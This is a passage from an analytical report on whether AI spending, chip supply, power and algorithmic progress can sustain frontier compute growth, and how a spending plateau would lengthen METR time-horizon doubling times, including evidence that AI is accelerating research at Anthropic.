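| Delays within and between chips | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

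Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. It based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that drew 27 megawatts during training. The run planned for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a shorter number format to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 gives about 200, so the run would need that many times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

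The industry is well on the way to that amount. The Indiana site has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, already within the study's range for a single site in 2030. OpenAI expects its total capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. By the study's estimate, the largest run of 2030 could draw on about 8 gigawatts, so OpenAI could have that much three years early, although it needs most of its capacity for other work. In a later paper, Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI estimate that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 gigawatts.

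The chip limit also looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. The planned run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one lab can get at most a fifth of the world's chips, the world must have about 100 million. It had 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. That stock would reach 100 million near the end of 2027 if it grew 2.6 times a year, or in 2028 if it only doubled each year.

That assumes chip production keeps expanding. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip. The 2024 study had already identified both. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the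 wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If training computation grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 operations in late 2029. If total AI spending kept growing 1.7 times a year, it would reach 5 percent of world output at about the same time, having passed 2 percent two years earlier. It is therefore not clear that shortages of power and chips would limit growth before a shortage of money does.

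Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise finds that the trends can continue until 2030, and lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons they might not. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's data-centre projects that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute.

### A gradual slowdown or a sudden fall

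The convergence dates at the start of this section's table assume that spending growth stays constant and then falls abruptly to 5 percent.

If spending growth fell evenly from 1.7 times a year towards 1.05, spending would take about twice as long to reach each ceiling, because it would outgrow output by only half as much on average. Its share of world output would reach 2 percent in 2029, 5 percent in 2033 and 10 percent in 2036. By the halfway point, spending would be growing about 1.34 times a year.

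The market researcher IDC forecast in February 2026 that growth in AI infrastructure spending would slow from more than 30 percent a year through 2027 to around 25 percent a year after that, according to EMSNow's *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (2026). Even at 25 percent, spending would grow much faster than the economy, and its share of output would double every four years.

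*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts a sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, its growth would fall to 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. This is close to what full convergence would allow. If spending grows 5 percent a year and a dollar buys 30 percent more compute each year, newly bought compute grows about 1.37 times a year.

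Long lead times make a slowdown gradual only if investors wait for results. If they keep raising spending instead, long lead times make it easier to overspend. Suppose investors need two years to learn whether spending 1 percent of world output on AI pays. If spending grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, it will reach 2.6 percent by then. If only 2 percent is worth spending, spending has to fall by about a quarter, and it could fall further if investors lose confidence. With a lead time of three years, the share would be above 4 percent.

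A fall in spending would set the industry back by several years, but the world's compute would keep growing. If capex dropped from 2 to 1 percent of output and then grew 30 percent a year, it would take 3.2 years to regain its earlier share. When purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, the latest year's purchases make up 60 percent of everything bought so far. If spending then halved and each dollar bought 30 percent more compute, total compute would still grow by 39 percent in the following year, before subtracting chips that wear out. It would have grown by 150 percent if purchases had kept growing 2.5-fold.

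Long-term contracts would soften such a fall, since some of Anthropic's commitments run until 2045. But contracts only help if customers can pay, and the hyperscalers can no longer cover their capex from their own cash flow if lenders and shareholders withdraw. Companies are also committing money faster than they can learn what it earns. It therefore seems somewhat more likely that spending will overshoot and then partly fall back than that its growth will decline smoothly.

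## What keeps improving once spending stops outgrowing the economy?

AI developers would gain computing capacity even in a year when spending did not rise. Each year's capital spending adds to the stock of working chips, and the stock keeps growing until companies retire as much compute as they buy. Chip designers would also keep increasing the compute that each dollar buys, and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of compute.

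### Flat spending still adds compute

Suppose that spending has grown 1.7 times a year for many years, and that each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as it did the year before. Purchases of compute then grow 1.7 × 1.3, or 2.21, times a year, and the stock grows at the same rate. If companies buy one unit of compute in the last year of the boom and never retire a chip, the stock at the end of that year is:

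**1 + 1/2.21 + 1/2.21² + … = 1 / (1 − 1/2.21) ≈ 1.83 units**

Spending then goes flat. In the first flat year the same money buys 1.3 units, so the stock rises to 3.13 units, 1.71 times its previous size. In the second year the money buys 1.69 units and the stock grows by a factor of 1.54. That factor falls to 1.46 in the third year and 1.41 in the fourth, and tends towards 1.3, the yearly growth factor of price-performance. After four flat years the stock is 5.4 times as large as at the end of the boom. Four more boom years would have made it 24 times as large.

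The stock grows slightly faster if AI's share of output stays constant, because spending then rises with the economy. If the economy grows 5 percent a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1.75 in the first year, and this annual factor then falls towards 1.37.

Retiring old chips lowers these figures, as the table shows for completely flat spending.

| Year of flat spending | No retirements | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 3 years |
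|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Growth over all five years | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

Retiring old chips removes little compute at first, because few chips are old after a boom in spending. If chips last five years, those retired in the first year of flat spending account for only about 2 percent of all compute. Total compute eventually grows 1.3 times a year however long chips last, since the compute bought and the compute retired each year both grow by 30 percent. If price-performance stopped improving, total compute would stop growing after one chip lifetime, because companies would then spend their whole budget on replacing old chips with equally good ones.

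Companies seem to keep chips for longer than five years. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud service Azure retired several types of Nvidia machine seven to nine years after their chips launched. Ornn runs a market for computing power, so it benefits if people believe chips hold their value. The software engineer Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud division that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, but he notes that hard data are scarce. Cottier and colleagues wrote off 28 percent a year for lost market value, but an old chip that still works performs as many operations as when it was new.

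A chip can also become worthless before it breaks. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that this happens when the chip's electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. A long plateau in spending could make this happen sooner, because cheaper compute from newer chips would reduce what old ones earn. For now, a shortage of chips keeps old ones profitable.

### How much more compute does a dollar buy each year?

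Once spending is flat, the stock of compute grows in the long run at the rate that price-performance improves. Epoch AI puts the historical rate at 30 percent a year, which would double the compute that a dollar buys every 2.6 years.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose faster, by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), or 45 percent without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI divided the total theoretical computing power of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which helps explain why newly installed compute grew 2.7 times that year instead of the expected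 2.2 times.

Three years with one such jump is a short period for judging a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of 49 percent a year.

For a plateau lasting many years, 30 to 40 percent is still the safer assumption. The 49 percent figure covers only the chips, not the servers, networking and buildings, whose cost per unit of compute may fall more slowly. It also uses theoretical peak speeds, which chips do not reach in practice.

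A spending plateau could change how fast price-performance improves. Chipmakers would have less revenue growth to pay for new designs, but they would also have to compete harder on price. Google gets its TPU v6e chips at close to production cost and pays about 40 percent as much per unit of performance as buyers of Nvidia's GB300 do. Nvidia therefore has room to cut prices, although a cut in its margin would raise price-performance only once.

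### Do the higher prices of 2026 weaken these estimates?

The sales data end in 2025, before the rent for AI chips rose sharply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and late October 2026 the rent rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 and 35 percent for the older H100. The figures come from Ornn, via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same two firms but gives increases of 143 percent for the H200 and 54 percent for the H100, and adds that H100 rents first fell about 23 percent in the first quarter.

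Even the current rental price of an H100 is uncertain. In mid-October an index of actual transactions put it at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But prices are clearly rising. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that the cloud company Nebius announced its second price rise in three months, of 17 to 21 percent for selected Nvidia chips and about 41 percent for memory.

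A lab that rents its chips pays these increases directly. If the rent of a chip rises by 35 percent, a dollar buys 26 percent less of its time, which roughly cancels a year of normal improvement. But high rents reflect a shortage, so they don't show the long-run rate of improvement. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the demand for H100s to companies that cannot get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. That shortage should ease if spending stops growing quickly.

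Higher purchase prices would do more damage, but they would mostly lower the level of price-performance rather than its growth rate. If they wiped out one year of 30 percent gains and never came down, price-performance would still grow by an average of 22 percent a year over four years.

The quantity of chips sold in 2026 also suggests that a dollar still buys more compute each year. Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold yearly growth in new computing power, while hyperscaler capex grew by a factor of 1.7 to 1.84 a year, which implies that compute per dollar rose 36 to 47 percent a year. The comparison is rough, since hyperscalers are not the only buyers and spend much of their capex on things other than chips.

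### How fast do algorithms improve?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Language models seem to have improved faster. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that the compute they needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three a year between 2012 and 2023.

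That threefold figure has become standard, but it is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The estimate depends on the assumption that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false, and one critic calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The figure also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches models to reason.

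Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They first combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

**C = k × ln F + b**

Here *k* is the capability gained each time compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7), and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe at different sizes. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

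The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because *k* is estimated from only twelve models. Two of the three Llama families give rates of 4 and 5 times a year, and the third gives 20. With the central values, better algorithms and data would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed. Frontier capability has actually risen by about 0.55 units a year.

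| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress among the most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training, including later stages | 10 times | 2–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2–200 around his own guess of 20 |

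### Why is catching up so much faster?

The last row of the table comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach it fell over time. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose was about 60-fold.

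Estimates from individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is very sensitive to single models. A commenter suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate was too high, because newer models often train on material resembling the benchmarks and use more compute to answer each question. But the commenter's own forecast implied a 13-fold fall over the following year.

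Catching up is easier than moving ahead because the more capable model already exists. Developers can train a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3 percent of its training compute. Competitors also know that the result is possible and often have some idea how the first developer achieved it.

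A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but it does not by itself let anyone reach a higher capability with the same compute. Scher states that his estimate covers only catching up to existing capabilities, so multiplying the largest lab's compute by 16 or 60 each year would greatly exaggerate its progress.

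Users would still benefit from this faster rate during a plateau. Scher cites a study by Gundlach and co-authors, which found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. If the frontier slowed, however, followers would eventually have fewer new capabilities to copy.

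### Is compute scaling running out of steam anyway?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in a series of essays that adding compute is becoming a poor way to improve AI, however much investors are willing to pay. In pre-training, capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by about the same factor. Ord thinks developers have already made most of the multiplications they can afford.

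Developers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from whether it succeeded. The model may write thousands of words before it receives one piece of feedback, and Ord estimates that this makes the method 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than pre-training. What the model learns this way also carries over less well to other tasks. A third option is to let the model compute for longer before it answers, but the developer pays for the extra computation on every question. Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, though he says researchers may find new ways to use compute.

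One reply to Ord is that effective compute would keep growing quickly even if AI's share of output stopped rising. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold about every 1.6 years. During the boom, when training compute grew fivefold a year, a tenfold increase took about 10 months with the same algorithmic progress.

The hardware figure hardly affects this result, since lowering it to 1.3 lengthens the time for a tenfold rise only to 1.7 years. The rate of algorithmic improvement matters more. A tenfold rise would take 1.1 years if algorithms improved sixfold a year, and nearly seven if they did not improve at all. Ord also doubts that a tenfold increase in compute still adds as much capability as it used to, and the reply does not address this.

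The reply is weakest in assuming that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year without rapid growth in compute. All the estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the measured progress may have depended on that growth. In experiments described by Epoch AI, Gundlach and co-authors compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, without any new invention.

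If the same relation held at the frontier, a fourfold yearly increase in training compute would raise measured efficiency by a factor of about 1.8 a year. New ideas would then contribute only a factor of 1.7 to the standard estimate of a threefold yearly gain. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and spending flat, effective compute would rise tenfold every 2.3 years instead of every 1.6. This is only an illustration, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, many orders of magnitude fewer than a frontier training run.

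Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. In some models of AI progress, algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on the compute available for experiments. That compute would still grow during a plateau, but more slowly than before.

Models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is the best evidence that AI could keep improving once spending stops outgrowing the economy. Epoch AI considers better training data a more likely explanation than algorithms that work best at large scale. Developers could keep improving their data after spending growth slows, but they increasingly use other models to generate it, which also takes compute.

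## How much longer would capability doubling times become?

Once AI's share of output stops rising, a frontier lab's compute would eventually grow by a factor of only about 1.35 a year, compared with roughly 4 in recent years. How much this would slow AI progress depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving at their current pace.

Researchers usually measure capability doubling times using the time horizon, which was introduced in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the time a task takes people to the model's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

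A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long it takes the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Two answers from the same slowdown

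Suppose that the time horizon rises by a fixed factor each time effective compute doubles. The doubling time of the horizon is then inversely proportional to the growth of effective compute, measured in logarithms. If compute growth falls from 4 to 1.35 times a year, and algorithmic progress changes from 3 times to *a* times a year, doubling times lengthen by a factor of:

**(ln 4 + ln 3) / (ln 1.35 + ln a)**

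If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, doubling times would lengthen by a factor of 2.485 / 1.399, or about 1.8. A horizon that used to double every 4 months would then double about every 7 months.

But algorithmic progress could also fall in proportion to compute growth. Measured in logarithms, compute growth drops from 1.386 to 0.300, or to 22 percent of its old value. If algorithmic progress dropped by the same proportion, it would go from 3 times to 1.27 times a year. Doubling times would then be 4.6 times as long, so a 4-month doubling time would become about 18 months.

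A model with a 16-hour horizon needs 3.4 doublings to reach tasks that take a person a working month, or about 170 hours. At 4 months per doubling, that would take 14 months. After the slowdown, it would take two years if algorithmic progress kept its pace, and more than five years if it slowed along with compute growth.

The lower estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve today, which is very uncertain. Doubling times would become 1.5 times as long if algorithms now improve sixfold a year, and 2.5 times as long if they improve 1.5-fold. The higher estimate is 4.6 times as long whatever the present rate, because compute growth and algorithmic progress slow by the same proportion. If half of algorithmic progress depended on compute growth, doubling times would become 2.6 times as long, rising from 4 months to about 10.

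### Why algorithms might slow down with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the best-developed argument for proportional slowing. Their model starts with an equation for the time horizon *Y*:

**Y = F(A × C)**

Here *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. *F* can be any smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. This assumes that nothing else affects the horizon, not even the compute a model uses while it works on a task.

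The model also needs an equation for how algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues take it from the economics of growth, where researchers use similar equations to describe the production of ideas:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

*E* is the compute that a lab spends on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Both λ and β are positive. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research more than people or ideas do. This assumption also rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing the research themselves.

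Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithms settle at a steady growth rate too. When they improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and their growth rate falls. When they improve too slowly, it rises. The growth rate stays constant only when A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, which means:

**growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E**

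All growth rates here are logarithms of yearly growth factors. In the example above, fourfold compute growth produced threefold algorithmic progress, so λ/β would be ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79.

The growth of the horizon follows from the equation for *Y*. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Then:

**growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)**

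Whitfill and colleagues next assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of the compute a lab uses for research and development (R&D), so that *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting the steady growth of algorithms gives their main result:

**growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute**

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β is also constant, γ must have been constant, which makes *F* a power law. If *F* remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles its doubling time.

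The prediction of proportional slowing comes entirely from the assumed equation for algorithmic progress. The horizon and compute would both have grown at constant rates even if algorithms had improved threefold every year regardless of compute. Their constant growth therefore fits both answers in the example equally well and does not show that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

That equation has some support. Epoch AI also expects slower compute growth to mean fewer or smaller experiments and to make new algorithms harder to find. But it is still unclear whether halving compute growth would halve algorithmic progress or reduce it by only a tenth.

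### The slowdown would take years to reach its full size

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to a change in compute growth. They say the gap to the new steady rate halves within months when compute is growing quickly, and takes only slightly longer to halve in a slowdown. They also ignore the time between acquiring compute and releasing a model trained on it.

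Under a spending ceiling, the adjustment would be much slower. In the model, the doubling time of algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new value in ln 2 / (λ × growth of *E*) years, where *E* is experimental compute. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute makes algorithms improve twice as fast at any given moment. Moving halfway then takes half a year if compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, and 2.3 years if it grows by a factor of 1.35. A smaller λ makes the adjustment slower still.

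The two results in the example are then the beginning and end of the same process. Suppose compute growth suddenly slows to a factor of 1.35 a year, with λ equal to 1. The lab still has a lot of compute for experiments, so at first algorithms improve as fast as before and the horizon doubles every 7 months. After one year it doubles every 11 to 12 months, after two years every 14, and after five years every 17.

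### How well do two model families fit the theory?

Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the theory's claims, that *F* is a power law. If it is, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models trained with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms.

They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For the Qwen models, they estimated horizons from benchmark scores.

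This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The fit let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level but required all of them to share one slope. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after accounting for the different starting levels.

The largest models did somewhat worse than the straight line predicted, perhaps partly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The larger models had more parameters but no more data, which is an inefficient use of compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

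After this adjustment, γ is 0.454, so doubling training compute without changing the algorithms multiplies the horizon by 2^0.454, or 1.37. Given how fast horizons and training compute grew, this value implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, close to the standard estimate.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line still bends slightly at the top. A bigger limitation is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show what happens to algorithmic progress when compute growth slows.

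### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To turn the theory into dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, excluding compute for serving users, from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years up to 2030, they used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–30 rate after 2030, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate.

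On these assumptions, growth in OpenAI's compute stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models can complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability, but only two years for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability.

Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the way to them lies after the slowdown. If growth slows abruptly, the delay is:

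**doublings still needed when growth slows × (new doubling time − old doubling time)**

The slowdown does not delay milestones that models reach before it begins. A working month is a little over four working weeks, so going from a week to a month takes about two doublings. In the forecast, those two doublings add two years of delay, so each doubling takes roughly a year longer, about 19 months instead of 7.

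Requiring higher reliability delays a milestone much as requiring a longer task does, because models can complete short tasks reliably before long ones. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculates that moving from 50 to 80 percent reliability postpones a milestone by only a few months on the fast recent trend, but by around a year on the slower historical one. At 7 months per doubling, a year is 1.7 doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at 19 months per doubling.

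### Researchers, diminishing returns and a temporary escape

Adding researchers to the model weakens the link between compute and algorithms. In the appendix, Whitfill and colleagues use a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and experiments, with about two thirds of the weight on researchers. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, they estimate that horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. With their parameters and fourfold initial compute growth, the fall is 43 percent, which hardly changes the result.

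Including researchers in the model changes the estimate more if spending reaches a ceiling. When compute growth falls from 4 to 1.35 times a year, doubling times become about 3.1 times as long, so 4 months would become 12, compared with 18 in the version without researchers. But a lab whose budget barely grew could not keep increasing its staff by 60 percent a year. Whitfill and colleagues think staff and compute growth would plausibly slow together, because both depend on the same investment. If they slowed by the same proportion, doubling times would become 4.6 times as long, as in the version without researchers.

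Diminishing returns have a larger effect on the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that lets γ fall as compute rises, which raised R² to 0.972. Even a slight bend at the top of the data can raise the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven, because each further doubling of the horizon then requires multiplying compute by more than the last one did. The better fit is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a straight line.

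There is also an argument for increasing returns. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) describes a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, because it could do tasks of any length. Horizon growth would then have to become faster than exponential at some point. If returns are increasing, the main forecast would overstate the delay, but there is little data on how soon faster-than-exponential growth would begin.

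Labs could also postpone the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. Suppose a lab's R&D compute grows only 2.2-fold a year and the lab initially uses a tenth of it for training, the share Whitfill and colleagues assume in their appendix. If the lab still increases training compute fivefold a year, the share used for training rises to 23 percent after one year and 52 percent after two. With λ/β at 0.95, the value they give for OpenAI, the horizon grows 44 percent faster in the first year than it would with constant shares, and 24 percent faster in the second.

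In the third year, training would need more than all of the lab's R&D compute. So a compute slowdown might not show up in the horizons of new models for a year or two, and it could look sudden when it did.

### METR's trend since 2024

The forecast was based on horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, after expanding its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. The table compares doubling times on the original and expanded suites.

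| Models released | Earlier tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row changes little because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. On the expanded tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the choice of tasks can't explain the whole change, because even on the earlier tasks, doubling times since 2024 are much shorter than the long-run figure.

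A more basic problem is that multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This conflicts with a power law for *F*, under which both tenfold increases require multiplying compute by the same factor.

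Horizon growth was faster after models had passed through the easy stretch, even though the stretch could have made growth look too fast while they were in it. On the expanded tasks, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months between GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes, March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025). It then doubled in less than 4 months, on average, up to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025). METR's confidence intervals for the two Claude models are wide but do not overlap.

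The human completion times are another weak point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in these times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

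It is also unclear how far faster progress extends beyond METR's tasks. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of capability, but these largely cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up, although only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

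On real research work at OpenAI, how fast agents' time horizon grows depends on the reliability required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so their time horizon at low reliability more than doubled in seven months.

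In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at 80 percent reliability instead. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would imply. METR reports that the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar on its own tasks, which are tidier than most real work. If the two trends diverge on real work, METR's doubling times overstate how quickly AI is becoming dependable.

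### Did compute speed up as well?

If the model of Whitfill and colleagues is right, horizons can grow faster only if compute does too. Horizons double every 196 days when compute grows fourfold a year. For them to double every 131 days, compute would have to grow eightfold a year, and for them to double every 89 days, it would have to grow 21-fold.

Nothing close to that has happened. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Even tripling its spending in 2026 buys OpenAI only about 2.3 times as much chip time, because chip rents are about 30 percent higher.

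The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026. According to the resulting report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth of training compute did not cause this.

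METR's finding covers only training compute, so the model could in principle still be right if experimental compute grew fast enough. But experimental compute would have to grow about 50-fold a year to make progress 1.9 times as fast, assuming that capability in the benchmark index rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, training compute grows fourfold a year and λ/β is 0.95. Anthropic's spending on all compute and infrastructure grew less than fourfold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

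There are good reasons to doubt the size of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other labs. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. Much of the evidence also comes from models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) says that results from the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

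Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this use of AI from their model by assumption.

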